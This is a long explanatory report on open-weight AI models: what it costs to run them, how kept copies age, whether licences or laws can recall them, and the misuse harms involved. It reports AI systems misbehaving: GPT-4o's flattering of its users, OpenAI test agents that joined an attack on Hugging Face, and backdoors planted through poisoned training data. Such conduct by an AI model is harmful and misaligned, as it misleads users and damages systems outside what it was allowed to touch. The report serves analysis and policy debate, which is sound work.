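| Kimi K3, mostly at 4 bits | 1.4 TB or more | Sixteen H200s (141 GB each) | About $512,000 |

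Servers, electricity and maintenance cost extra. Chip prices fluctuate a lot, so the table is a better guide to the gap between models than to what a buyer would pay today. Newer chips have more memory, and vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) recommends eight NVIDIA B300s or AMD MI355Xs. Moonshot suggests 64 or more chips to serve many users efficiently, according to the cloud company Hyperstack.

K3 fits on an ordinary hard drive, so someone can keep a copy now and rent machines to run it later. But only owners of small models are likely to be able to use them every day without relying on anyone else. Publishing a model like K3 gives most people a choice of hosts. It is hard to say how this would have worked out for GPT-4o's users, because OpenAI has not published the model's size.

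### How a kept model ages

Downloaded weights don't change, so the model becomes less useful as the world changes. A model whose training data ended in 2024 wasn't trained on later tax law and may present outdated rules as current. Its owner can connect it to a search engine or paste in the current rules, but this helps less with facts the owner doesn't realize are out of date.

Connections to other software break too. If a calendar service changes the format of the requests it accepts, a model trained on the old format will keep producing it, and someone has to write code to convert it to the new one. Kimi K2 had a similar problem when a conversation contained tool calls from another system. It copied their unfamiliar labels into its own calls, which vLLM rejected.

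The software that runs the model also goes out of date. When Moonshot published K3 in July 2026, vLLM could run it only from prepackaged images, which bundle a program with everything it depends on. These images included several components that had not been officially released. The user with sixteen H200s ran K3 with SGLang, but vLLM failed because of a memory fault. An owner can save a working image with the weights and hash both. The saved software stays usable as long as the owner has chips that can run it. A later chip may need newer software, and the owner would then have to check the model's behavior again.

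Old software may have security holes, so an owner who freezes everything should probably keep the machine offline. The model then couldn't search the web to make up for its dated knowledge.

Finally, people keep finding weaknesses in models that are already in use. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested how often released models gave unsafe answers and whether they still refused harmful requests when these were reworded. It found weaknesses, and the results also depended on the prompts and sampling settings, so an owner who changes the settings may make a model less safe without changing its weights. In a wider comparison, the three commercial models gave unsafe answers to between 2.5% and 5.5% of requests, generally a lower rate than the open-weight models.

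Owners can try to repair such a weakness by fine-tuning, but this alters the model they meant to keep, and may change more than the fault. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on examples of computer code, using very small adjustments, and then asked it to continue passages from Wikipedia. After only 42 rounds, their test could distinguish the new version from the old one more than half the time, although the passages had nothing to do with code. The owner of a repaired model might not notice a difference that a test can measure.

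Owners can at least decide whether to accept the repair, and they can keep the original file and go back to it. They can also fine-tune without changing the original weights, storing the changes in a small separate file that they can remove later.

### What would settle the question

The methods for comparing hosts could also show how well a downloaded copy preserves the behavior of the service it replaces. While the original is still running, researchers would collect many answers to prompts that matter to its users, such as medical notes to summarize or conversations about grief, and repeat this on another day to measure how much the original varies on its own. They would then run the copy with the same prompts and settings on different hardware, on several hosts, and a few years later with newer software. If the copy's answers differed from the original's no more than the original's differed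 between days, the premise that a downloaded model keeps behaving the same way would hold for those uses.

Statistical tests can detect differences that no user would care about and miss a change that appears only in rare situations. So the researchers should also ask regular users to talk to the original and the copy without knowing which is which. The studies of hosts compare texts, token scores and tool calls, but do not test whether people who rely on a model would recognize it.

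The provider would have to cooperate, because outsiders don't know the system prompt, the settings or the memory software that shaped the original's answers. Moonshot already publishes reference results for its own service, which others can compare with their own results. OpenAI could have published both the weights and reference results for GPT-4o before retiring it from ChatGPT.

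## Can released weights be taken back by licence, host or law?

Once weights are public, no developer or government can erase the files from a stranger's disk. Advocates and critics of release mostly agree that public weights can't be taken back, and in this sense they are right. But a developer can end the legal permission to use a model, a website can stop offering it, and a government can punish companies that run it. For most people, any of these could matter as much as deletion, because a copy that still exists can become illegal to use or hard to find.

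### What licences allow

A licence is the developer's permission to copy and use the weights. Some licences give that permission permanently, while others let the developer end it. The table compares four common licences.

| Licence | How permission can end | Updates and remote control |
|---|---|---|
| Apache License 2.0 | The copyright permission is irrevocable. Users lose the patent permission if they bring a patent suit over the work | No terms |
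| Llama 3 Community License | Meta may end it if the user breaks the terms, and the user must then delete the model | No terms |
| Gemma Terms of Use, as Google first published them in 2024 | Google may end it if the user breaks the terms, and the user must then delete the model | Google may restrict use that it believes breaks the terms, "remotely or otherwise". Users must make reasonable efforts to use the latest version |
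| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, used for Stable Diffusion | The copyright permission is irrevocable, but a list of forbidden uses limits it | The licensor may restrict forbidden uses remotely. Users must make reasonable efforts to use the latest version |

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b under the Apache licence, so it could publish a successor on stricter terms but could not change the terms for people who already have a copy. Under the Llama licence, Meta can end a user's permission only if the user breaks the terms, so it can't do so just to move users to a newer model.

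The duty to make "reasonable efforts" to use the latest version is a bigger problem for someone who wants to keep an old model. Someone who stays with an early version of Stable Diffusion because they prefer its pictures is arguably breaking the licence. But "reasonable efforts" is vague, and it is unclear whether a later model with a different design counts as a new version of the same model.

Google has a legal right to restrict use remotely, but no means of exercising it on someone else's computer. A weights file is a list of numbers, and nothing in it contacts Google. Google can block an account only on its own servers.

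There is no well-known case of a court ordering someone to delete a copy of Llama, Gemma or Stable Diffusion for breaking these terms. The nearest example is the leak of Meta's first LLaMA model. In early 2023 Meta gave the model only to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week somebody posted the weights on a public forum. Meta got the code-sharing site GitHub to take down a tool for downloading them, but copies continued to circulate.

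A developer that did go to court might also struggle to enforce the licence, because it is uncertain whether copyright covers model weights. Copyright protects works with a human author, and a computer sets the weights automatically during training. If copyright doesn't cover them, the licence is only a contract, and it may not bind someone who got the file from a friend and never agreed to the terms.

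Licences have most effect on large companies, which have lawyers and products that outsiders can inspect. Alderson's *Open weights are quietly closing up* reports that Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K2.6 requires companies with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name prominently in their products. But even large companies can be hard to check. After a joint investigation with the House select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that people can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

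### Three withdrawals

Publishers have sometimes removed models after release, but the models have generally stayed in use. In April 2024 a team at Microsoft published WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and took it down about a day later. The team said it had accidentally skipped a toxicity test that Microsoft requires before release. By then people had downloaded the weights and begun reposting them, which the Apache licence allowed. Commercial hosts went on offering the largest version long afterwards.

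In August 2024, the company Runway deleted its Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that had been public for almost two years. Many programs downloaded the model automatically from that page, and they stopped working for anyone without a saved copy. Other people soon put up mirrors, and users could fix their programs by changing one line, though anyone who couldn't edit a program had to wait for its maker to do it. The thousands of customized versions built on the model still worked.

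Google's removal of Gemma from AI Studio in the autumn of 2025 was narrower. AI Studio is a website where people can try Google's models without installing anything. It was the easiest way to use Gemma, and probably the only way many non-programmers knew. Senator Marsha Blackburn had complained that Gemma invented a sexual assault allegation against her, and Google replied that it had never meant Gemma to answer consumers' factual questions. After the removal, developers could still use Gemma through the API, and anyone could still download the weights.

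In all three cases the model remained available, but using it took more effort or knowledge. That can stop a casual user altogether, while it hardly delays an expert. This is unfortunate for both sides of the argument, because people who miss an old chatbot are often casual users and capable attackers are not.

Unofficial copies may also have been altered. A user can check a mirror against the original hash, but the page that displayed the hash may have disappeared with the model. An altered copy could behave differently or contain malicious code. In 2024, security researchers at JFrog found several dozen models on Hugging Face with malicious code hidden in the weights files, according to *Победа открытых весов*, an article on the debate in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

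All three models were also popular, so many people had copies before the withdrawal. If a model had only a few dozen downloads, its developer might be able to delete the only copy anyone could find. Very large models may face a similar problem, because few people can run them, so few have a reason to keep a copy. Advocates can reasonably call a release permanent if the model is popular, but an obscure model lasts only if somebody keeps a copy.

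### The US debate after Kimi K3

A government has powers that a publisher lacks, such as fining hosts and companies. In the summer of 2026, the US government considered whether to use such powers against open-weight models. Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3 on July 16 and promised the full weights by July 27. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* describes Kimi K3 as the first Chinese model to top a major coding leaderboard. Some officials wanted to bar American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei and the signatories of the July 24 letter opposed restrictions.

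On August 4 the White House left open models out of its new framework for government testing of advanced models before release, which an executive order of June 3 had called for. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework applies only to closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and does not clearly define either condition. It also states that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting open models once developers have released them.

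The White House had no plans to publish the framework, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Its wording is therefore known mainly from people who attended the briefings. They left without a firm promise. On the same day, officials told AI companies that they were considering whether to extend the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. Even an extended framework would not affect existing copies, because it is voluntary and concerns tests before release.

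Later proposals targeted users. On November 20, the chairmen of the two House committees published their report with twelve recommendations. They wanted to ban Chinese models from government systems and federal contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and prohibit buying them with federal cybersecurity grants, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The Department of Homeland Security had already excluded DeepSeek's technology from federal civilian agencies.

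The administration was also considering a milder measure. Under a plan that Reuters reported in November, companies that use Chinese models would have to disclose this on their websites. These would include Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. Officials hoped to discourage use of the models without imposing new restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, but it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support.

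Congress had not settled on a direction by December 1. The main bill on advanced AI, the FRONTIER Act, would create an emergency shutdown authority. Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it in the House in the summer. Trahan was rewriting it and might proceed without Obernolte, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The Leadership Now Project, a business group, wanted the government to be able to halt deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would instead have the Department of Commerce promote American open models. It passed a House subcommittee on September 1, according to its sponsor, Rep. Gabe Evans (2026).

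Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and the new Congress meets in January. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

Anthropic could obey an emergency shutdown order by switching off its servers, as it did in June, but a similar order for Kimi K3 could only stop Moonshot and American hosts from offering it.

In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that no bill can address catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks while letting anyone publish any model, whatever officials decide. He thinks some opponents of the FRONTIER Act demand that freedom and would call anything less an attack on open source. If he is right, a law addressing these risks would have to act before publication, at least for the most dangerous models.

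### Whom a government can reach

Export controls show that it is easier to restrict weights before they are public. In January 2025 the Department of Commerce issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of some advanced models. *The Open Weight Paradox* notes that the rule exempted any model whose weights the public could already get and share without restriction. The department said that the benefits of allowing such publication "currently outweigh the risks". A developer could therefore avoid the controls by publishing the weights, and CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that this would encourage other countries to turn to open models. The government rescinded the rule in May 2025.

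According to Lawfare, the June 2026 directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was the first US export control on a model rather than on the chips that train it. It was an unpublished letter to one company, Anthropic, and it worked within hours because Anthropic had every copy of the weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

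There are several such points, and they differ in how easily a government can find the people involved. It can instruct its own agencies and write conditions into contracts with suppliers. It knows where the large cloud companies and hosts are, and they have a lot to lose from breaking the law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the administration could sanction Chinese developers that had copied American models through distillation. Depending on their terms, sanctions could stop American companies from dealing with those developers.

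Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, write that China supports publishing model weights partly because the United States has no legal tools for regulating them once they are published. The US government may lack tools for regulating the weights themselves, but it can put pressure on the people and companies that use them.

Private copies are much harder to reach. In *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*, the Atlantic Council asks how a ban on Chinese models would apply to an American company running one on its own servers, an American startup that has improved one, or a modified version hosted in Europe. The first company might never tell anyone. The startup's model might have a new name and so much further training that people disagree about whether it is still Chinese. The European host would be outside American jurisdiction unless it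 did business in the United States. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask in *Where the Weight Lies* whether anyone could implement a ban at all.

The House committees compared Chinese models with Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, which Congress funded a $5 billion program to remove from American networks. They think models will be harder to remove, since a radio on a tower has a location and an owner. Even a company that wants to comply may need months to replace a model in its products.

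A ban's effect would also depend on the model's size. Most people who use a model as large as Kimi K3 depend on a host, so if the United States forbade hosting it, most American users would probably lose access or have to turn to a foreign service. A ban would hardly affect a model small enough to fit on a laptop, because the government would have to search the laptop to find it. Legislatures can make possession of a file a crime, as many have done with images of child sexual abuse. Such laws deter people and let the authorities prosecute those they catch, but the files still circulate.

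In the United States, a law of this kind could also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech. The case for protection is based on the encryption disputes of the 1990s, when some courts treated computer source code as speech because programmers write it to communicate ideas. The case against it is that nobody can read a model's weights and follow an argument in them.

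Vagle thinks that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections regardless of how courts answer that question. US courts are particularly suspicious of rules that make people get permission before they publish. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a prompt decision and quick access to a judge. Similar protections for weights would let the government block a dangerous release but make it harder for officials to block one by delaying their answer.

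### Old copies without successors

Governments and developers have much more control over the next model than over the last one. On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a developer would need a licence to export the weights of a model that met any one of three conditions:

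- Its training took at least 10^26 calculations. No released Chinese model had reached that level by October 20, and the largest had used about a fifth as many.
- It has at least two trillion parameters. Four Chinese models did, including Kimi K3.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, use or safety. The draft does not name the rankings that count.

The controls would not cover weights that are already public. Kimi K3 would remain free to use, but Moonshot would need a licence to publish a successor of the same size. ChinaTalk notes that this gives companies a reason to release their next models before the rule is final. China would also ban exports of AI with especially strong hacking abilities, but Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* notes an exception for anything already in the public domain. Chinese and American officials have both written rules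 that do not cover published weights.

The draft might change little in practice. Exports of open-source AI could qualify for streamlined procedures such as automatic licensing, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Colville thinks the main question is whether the licences will just add paperwork or give Beijing a new means of control. The ministries took comments until November 15, but companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement.

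Signs of a change appeared before the draft. In July Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models. The options included barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), an American think tank. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, which CNAS published after the October announcement, described the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's longtime support for open-weight models. Cheung and Wang had already expected China to adopt tiers, with basic models released freely, frontier models subject to security review and the most sensitive ones kept within China.

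Companies can also stop publishing weights without a government order. Meta was for years the best-known American developer of open-weight models, but it did not release the weights of Muse Spark, which followed Llama 4 in April 2026. It then published another model, Muse Glimmer, in August. Alderson also describes Alibaba as increasingly offering new models through its API first, and some versions only there. DeepSeek, however, has made its licences more permissive. None of this affected existing copies of Llama, but users who had expected Meta to keep publishing its best models could not make it do so.

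Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* makes the same complaint about American developers generally, whose open releases are voluntary and one-off, so nobody can plan around them. It proposes giving AI companies the antitrust exemption they want for cooperating on security if they release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each passes an independent risk evaluation. This would give users some assurance about future models, unlike a promise about one old model.

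*Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026) explains why an organization with a saved copy of a model might still need the developer's new releases. An organization that has relied on fine-tuning each new model could reach a "dead end" if the releases stop or the new terms are unacceptable. It could still run the last model and train it further, but it could not rebuild the model with different data or a different design, because the developer had never published the training data and recipe.

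They respond by building models from public data and code so that others can repeat every step. They have done this for a small model that sorts search results by relevance, using only a handful of graphics chips for most of the experiments. They concede that competing with industry across a wide range of abilities this way would be unrealistic. For now, an organization that needs a strong general model depends on what large developers choose to publish.

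Being limited to an old version of a model matters less to people who want that model unchanged, such as those who miss GPT-4o, than to a software company, whose product would stay the same while its competitors' products improved.

### What would show whether release is permanent

The known withdrawals are weak evidence about what a determined government could do, because the publishers acted voluntarily and did not threaten anyone who kept a copy. A stronger test would be a large country's ban on a popular model, with penalties for hosts and companies. Researchers would record how many people used the model before the ban and where they got it. Afterwards, they would check every few months whether someone without programming skills could still find and run a copy, whether its hash matched the original, and how much use had moved abroad or become hidden.

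If use of the model soon returned to its old level through foreign hosts and file sharing, advocates and critics would both be right to treat release as permanent. If use fell by 90% and stayed down, governments would have a partial form of recall, and advocates would have to admit that ordinary users can lose a released model too. Critics would still have to ask who the remaining users were. A user who can keep a working copy is protected, and that one copy is enough to make a full recall fail.

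## How much harm follows when released models cannot be repaired?

A single surviving copy makes a full recall fail, but the harm depends on what the copy can do and whom it affects. Somebody may use a released model to attack or abuse strangers. A faulty model may hurt its own users. The flattering version of GPT-4o, for example, could have kept doing so if OpenAI had been unable to withdraw it. A company may also build a product on a model with a hidden fault, which then affects customers who have never heard of the model. People who keep an old chatbot can choose to put up with its bad advice, but they can't consent to a cyberattack on the victim's behalf.

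### Altered image models and child sexual abuse material

The best-documented harm comes from image generators. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) states that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

The latest annual figures come from *Harm without limits* (2026) by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it. In 2025 its analysts identified 8,029 AI-generated images and videos showing realistic child sexual abuse. The foundation's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026) reports that this was 14% more than the year before. The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443, so still images fell by about a third if the charity counted both years in the same way. Analysts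 placed 65% of the AI videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

These counts include only what analysts found. Offenders also share material through encrypted channels that the charity can't see, so the true total is probably much higher.

The charity calls open-source systems the "tool of choice" for these offenders. They can run these systems on their own computers, without filters or an account, and customize them without much expertise. They share the customizations as small files that work with the same base model, and nobody can withdraw these files. In December 2025 analysts found 202 custom models on a single dark-web forum, some of which reproduce the likeness of identified victims. Offenders have trained such files on pictures of a woman the charity calls Olivia, who suffered the abuse between the ages of three and eight and is now in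 her twenties.

The Internet Watch Foundation also reports that some forums tell members not to use cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, and ban those who do, because the company running the service could trace them. This is good evidence that a provider's ability to monitor users deters at least the more careful offenders. It does not deter everyone, since analysts have found abuse images on online chatbot services. The foundation does not say how many of the 8,029 items came from open models.

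Newer figures are harder to interpret. British under-18s can report sexual images of themselves through a service called Report Remove. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports that included images the child believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*. Some of these fakes may have been made with ordinary photo editing or a hosted app, and children have been able to mark images as fake only since 2025.

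All this is a strong argument against releasing image generators without lasting safeguards. It applies less to GPT-4o, because the #keep4o campaign asked for text-only weights, which can't produce pictures. A text model can still take part in sexual role play about children, which the charity has found on some chatbot services.

### Cyberattacks in practice and in simulation

Bengio and colleagues noted in February 2026 that security analyses by AI companies had found criminals and state-linked groups using AI in cyber operations. But these companies mainly see what happens on their own servers, so they know much more about the misuse of hosted models than of downloaded ones. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about thirty organizations. If the group had used a downloaded model, the developer would have had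 nothing to report. The shortage of known attacks with open-weight language models is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

Casper and colleagues cite open-weight models fine-tuned for malicious tasks and thousands of others with their safeguards disabled. These models are evidence of interest, but not of how many victims there have been. Some people remove a model's refusals for harmless reasons, such as writing crime fiction.

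Tests give a better idea of what open models could do. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which reports tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. AISI gave the models 70 short hacking tasks, the hardest of which usually require at least ten years' experience. It also had them attack simulated company networks. One of these attacks requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 typically stalled after about step 11. Neither model's safeguards hindered the testers much.

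Kimi K3, released a month after GLM-5.2, is more capable. It completed a simulated attack on a network, TechInformed reports. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint project of UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. ExploitBench tests how far a model gets in turning a software flaw into a working attack. But in 41 tasks based on flaws in a component of the Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run code of its choice, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average. The assessment found K3 significantly weaker than the best recent models. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also describes clear progress since GLM-5.2, but no confirmed success on the evaluator's hardest set of tasks.

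The simulated networks had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. So the tests show that open-weight models can carry out substantial parts of an attack on an undefended network. It is reasonable to project that criminals will use them to do serious damage they could not otherwise have done, but the tests did not show this.

### Biological weapons

The evidence on biology is more indirect. There is no well-known case of a biological attack that depended on a language model, open or closed. AISI describes tests in which leading models outperformed PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory procedures and solving problems in experiments. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. But a novice would still need materials, equipment and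 practical skill, and written tests don't measure how much a model would help with those.

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to estimate the worst case by fine-tuning copies of the model to be dangerous in biology and hacking. It compared these copies with o3, its best reasoning model at the time, and with existing open-weight models. According to OpenAI's model card, even the fine-tuned copies did not reach the level of danger that the company classes as "High" in either field. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored close to the fine-tuned copy without such training.

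*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3 on one test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. DeepSeek and Moonshot models did about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. One could conclude from this that gpt-oss added little, or that open models in general were already close to a worrying level.

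OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in the outcome. The tests also cover only what its researchers could get the model to do in 2025, and others may later find better ways to train or use it.

Developers also differ in how cautious they are. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with, and that people who run it themselves can get around its safeguards.

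### Whether safeguards can survive release

Because people can remove a released model's refusals, developers have also tried to make finished models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, so far without much success. In their 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues cite several studies in which a small amount of further training restored the knowledge. Casper and colleagues think that enough training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can realistically hope only to make removing them slow and expensive.

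In data filtering, the developer searches the training documents for dangerous material, such as detailed texts on biological weapons, and removes it before training. The model never learns the material, so an attacker has to teach the model from scratch instead of recovering suppressed knowledge.

Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered data, then trying to restore the missing knowledge with further training on texts about biological threats. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 rounds and 300 million tokens of this further training, roughly the length of 3,000 books. That was more than ten times as much as with earlier methods that alter a finished model. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities, and the filtering took less than 1% as much computing as the original training.

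The result is promising, but the filter also discarded many harmless documents. A filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone put it into the conversation, for example through a search tool. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in the experiment, and it is unclear whether larger models would need stricter filtering. Filtering may also work poorly against hacking, because a model needs much of the same knowledge to find and repair software flaws as to exploit them.

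Casper and colleagues, however, report that OpenAI's researchers tried a form of filtering on gpt-oss and found it ineffective. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filter matter a great deal, but developers rarely publish how much data they removed, so outsiders can't easily tell why one attempt worked and another failed. OpenAI says in its model card that it reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material to prepare the data for gpt-oss. Filtering therefore offers only limited reassurance about a released GPT-4o.

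Filtering training data seems to work better for whole fields of technical knowledge than for general tendencies such as rudeness. Flattery is also a general tendency, so a developer probably could not have prevented GPT-4o's sycophancy by leaving out a few documents.

### What one more release adds

If safeguards don't last, the case for release depends on its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds. Suppose criminals attempt a certain attack 1,000 times a year and 0.4% of attempts succeed, resulting in four successful attacks. A new open model raises the success rate to 0.5% and, because it is cheap, doubles the number of attempts. There are now ten successful attacks a year, six more than before. If another open model already had the same effect, the release would add none.

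Tests of a model's abilities can help estimate the success rate, but they are little help in estimating the number of attempts, which may depend on cost. At developers' advertised prices, one of AISI's long network tests cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

People also disagree about whether the baseline should include hosted models. A hosted model may have the same abilities as an open one, but attackers have to get past its filters and risk losing their accounts. If they can do this easily, the hosted model belongs in the baseline and a similar open model adds little harm, but the open model adds a lot if they can't. Zhang notes that such baselines are often hard to establish.

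The test can also miss small increases in risk that add up across developers. If ten releases each raise the success rate by 0.1 percentage points over the one before, every developer can truthfully claim to have added little. Together they would raise the rate from 0.4% to 1.4%, and nobody could reverse any of the increases.

Open-weight models are a few months behind closed ones, according to recent estimates. Researchers calculate this lag by comparing the release dates of open and closed models that perform about equally well. Epoch AI, a research institute, measures performance with an index that combines many tests of ability. In May 2026, the institute estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January. One of its earlier estimates was three months, so the gap does not seem to be steadily closing on this measure.

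| Measure | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index of general ability | Leading models since January 2026 | Various | 4 months on average |
| CAISI's tests of general ability | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI's simulated networks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Nearly 7 months |

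The gap in hacking between open and closed models has narrowed since AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. But in April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances AISI had seen. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will catch up as quickly, and K3's weak results against the best recent models suggest that they may take longer.

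Releasing GPT-4o's text weights would probably add little to what criminals can do, because anyone can already download more capable models. GPT-4o's last dated snapshot scores 129 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, compared with 141 for gpt-oss-120b and 152 for Kimi K2.6, both of which are available for download. The index does not measure danger, and it does not cover the later version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT users had.

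Frontier models are different because open models don't yet match them. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights in June 2026, attackers would have had its abilities some months before open models could be expected to catch up. Much of the marginal risk lies in those months. After that, the release matters less because attackers would have equivalent models anyway.

### What defenders can do with a few months

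AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. Suppose a closed model that can find a new kind of software flaw appears in February, and an open model matches it in June. A software company with access to the closed model could search its own programs, publish a fix in April and persuade most customers to install it by June. Criminals who download the open model would then find fewer systems to attack.

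This only works if defenders get access early and act on what they find. A hospital with old equipment may need years to replace it, and small organizations may never install the repair. Zhang points out that defenders have to close every way in because an attacker needs only one, and cites an early poll in which experts thought AI might favor attackers in the short term.

In biology, a few months may not be enough. No one can update the human body against a new disease the way a company updates software. Covid-19 vaccines came unusually fast, but they still took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to the first approval, in Britain, and most of the world waited longer. Scientists also had the virus to work with, and they can't make a vaccine against a weapon that doesn't exist yet. Governments can use the time to improve disease monitoring or require sellers of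 synthetic DNA to check their orders, but these measures usually take years.

The lag gives almost no protection to victims of AI-generated abuse images, because each new image is itself the harm and there is no flaw to repair.

### The case that open models are no worse

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, rejects the idea that open models are inherently more dangerous and thinks restricting them would do more harm. Hosted models have also caused harm. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

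OpenAI had full control over these agents but wasn't watching them closely enough to use it in time. By its own account, it did not discover that they were probably responsible until July 20, a week after the attack ended. Once it knew, it could contain them, which nobody could have done if they had been running on a stranger's computers.

Open weights also help defenders. Tse and colleagues note that security teams can adapt a model and run it on their own machines to look for flaws or respond to an attack, without depending on a provider. The Cato Institute suggests that this flexibility helped during the Hugging Face attack, though it wrongly names Claude as the attacker. With open weights, auditors can examine a model's internal workings and check whether the developer's claims are true. AISI, which warns about irreversible misuse, uses open weights in some of its safety research.

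The harm also depends on the model's size. A small language model that runs on a laptop is unlikely to help much with a sophisticated cyberattack or a biological weapon. The largest open models are more capable, but they need expensive hardware and expertise, so for now mainly well-resourced groups can misuse them. Small models are the main problem for abuse material, however, because the image generators that offenders use to make it run on ordinary computers.

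### Faults that hurt users and customers

When a model's own faults cause harm, the number of people exposed matters most. Hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT when OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Far fewer would be at risk if a few thousand people ran that version at home, though they could do themselves serious harm. More people would be at risk if a company offered the old model in a popular companion app, and its customers might include teenagers who did not know about the fault.

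The harm can still be severe. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, had encouraged him. The lawsuit does not prove that it did, and it concerns a hosted model that OpenAI could have changed at any time. If the model's weights had been released, nobody could have changed every copy.

People who buy a product built on a released model have even less say. They may not know which model it uses, and its maker may not know about the fault. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data made a model misbehave when it received a particular phrase. Ordinary testing could miss a fault like this. Tse and colleagues add that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, so a company may create a new fault while adapting a model to its business.

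In December 2021 researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component used in a huge number of programs. Volunteers published repairs within days, but some organizations were still running vulnerable copies years later. Models may be harder to repair than ordinary software, because a programmer can correct a few lines of Log4j and leave the rest alone, while retraining a model can have side effects.

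So far, the evidence for this kind of harm in AI comes mostly from experiments. No fault that spread from one open model to many products has caused a well-known disaster. Hosted models can also have hidden faults, which outsiders are less likely to find. Tse and colleagues leave out the danger of people losing control of AI systems altogether, because they see no substantial evidence that releasing weights increases it.

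### Measurements that would narrow the dispute

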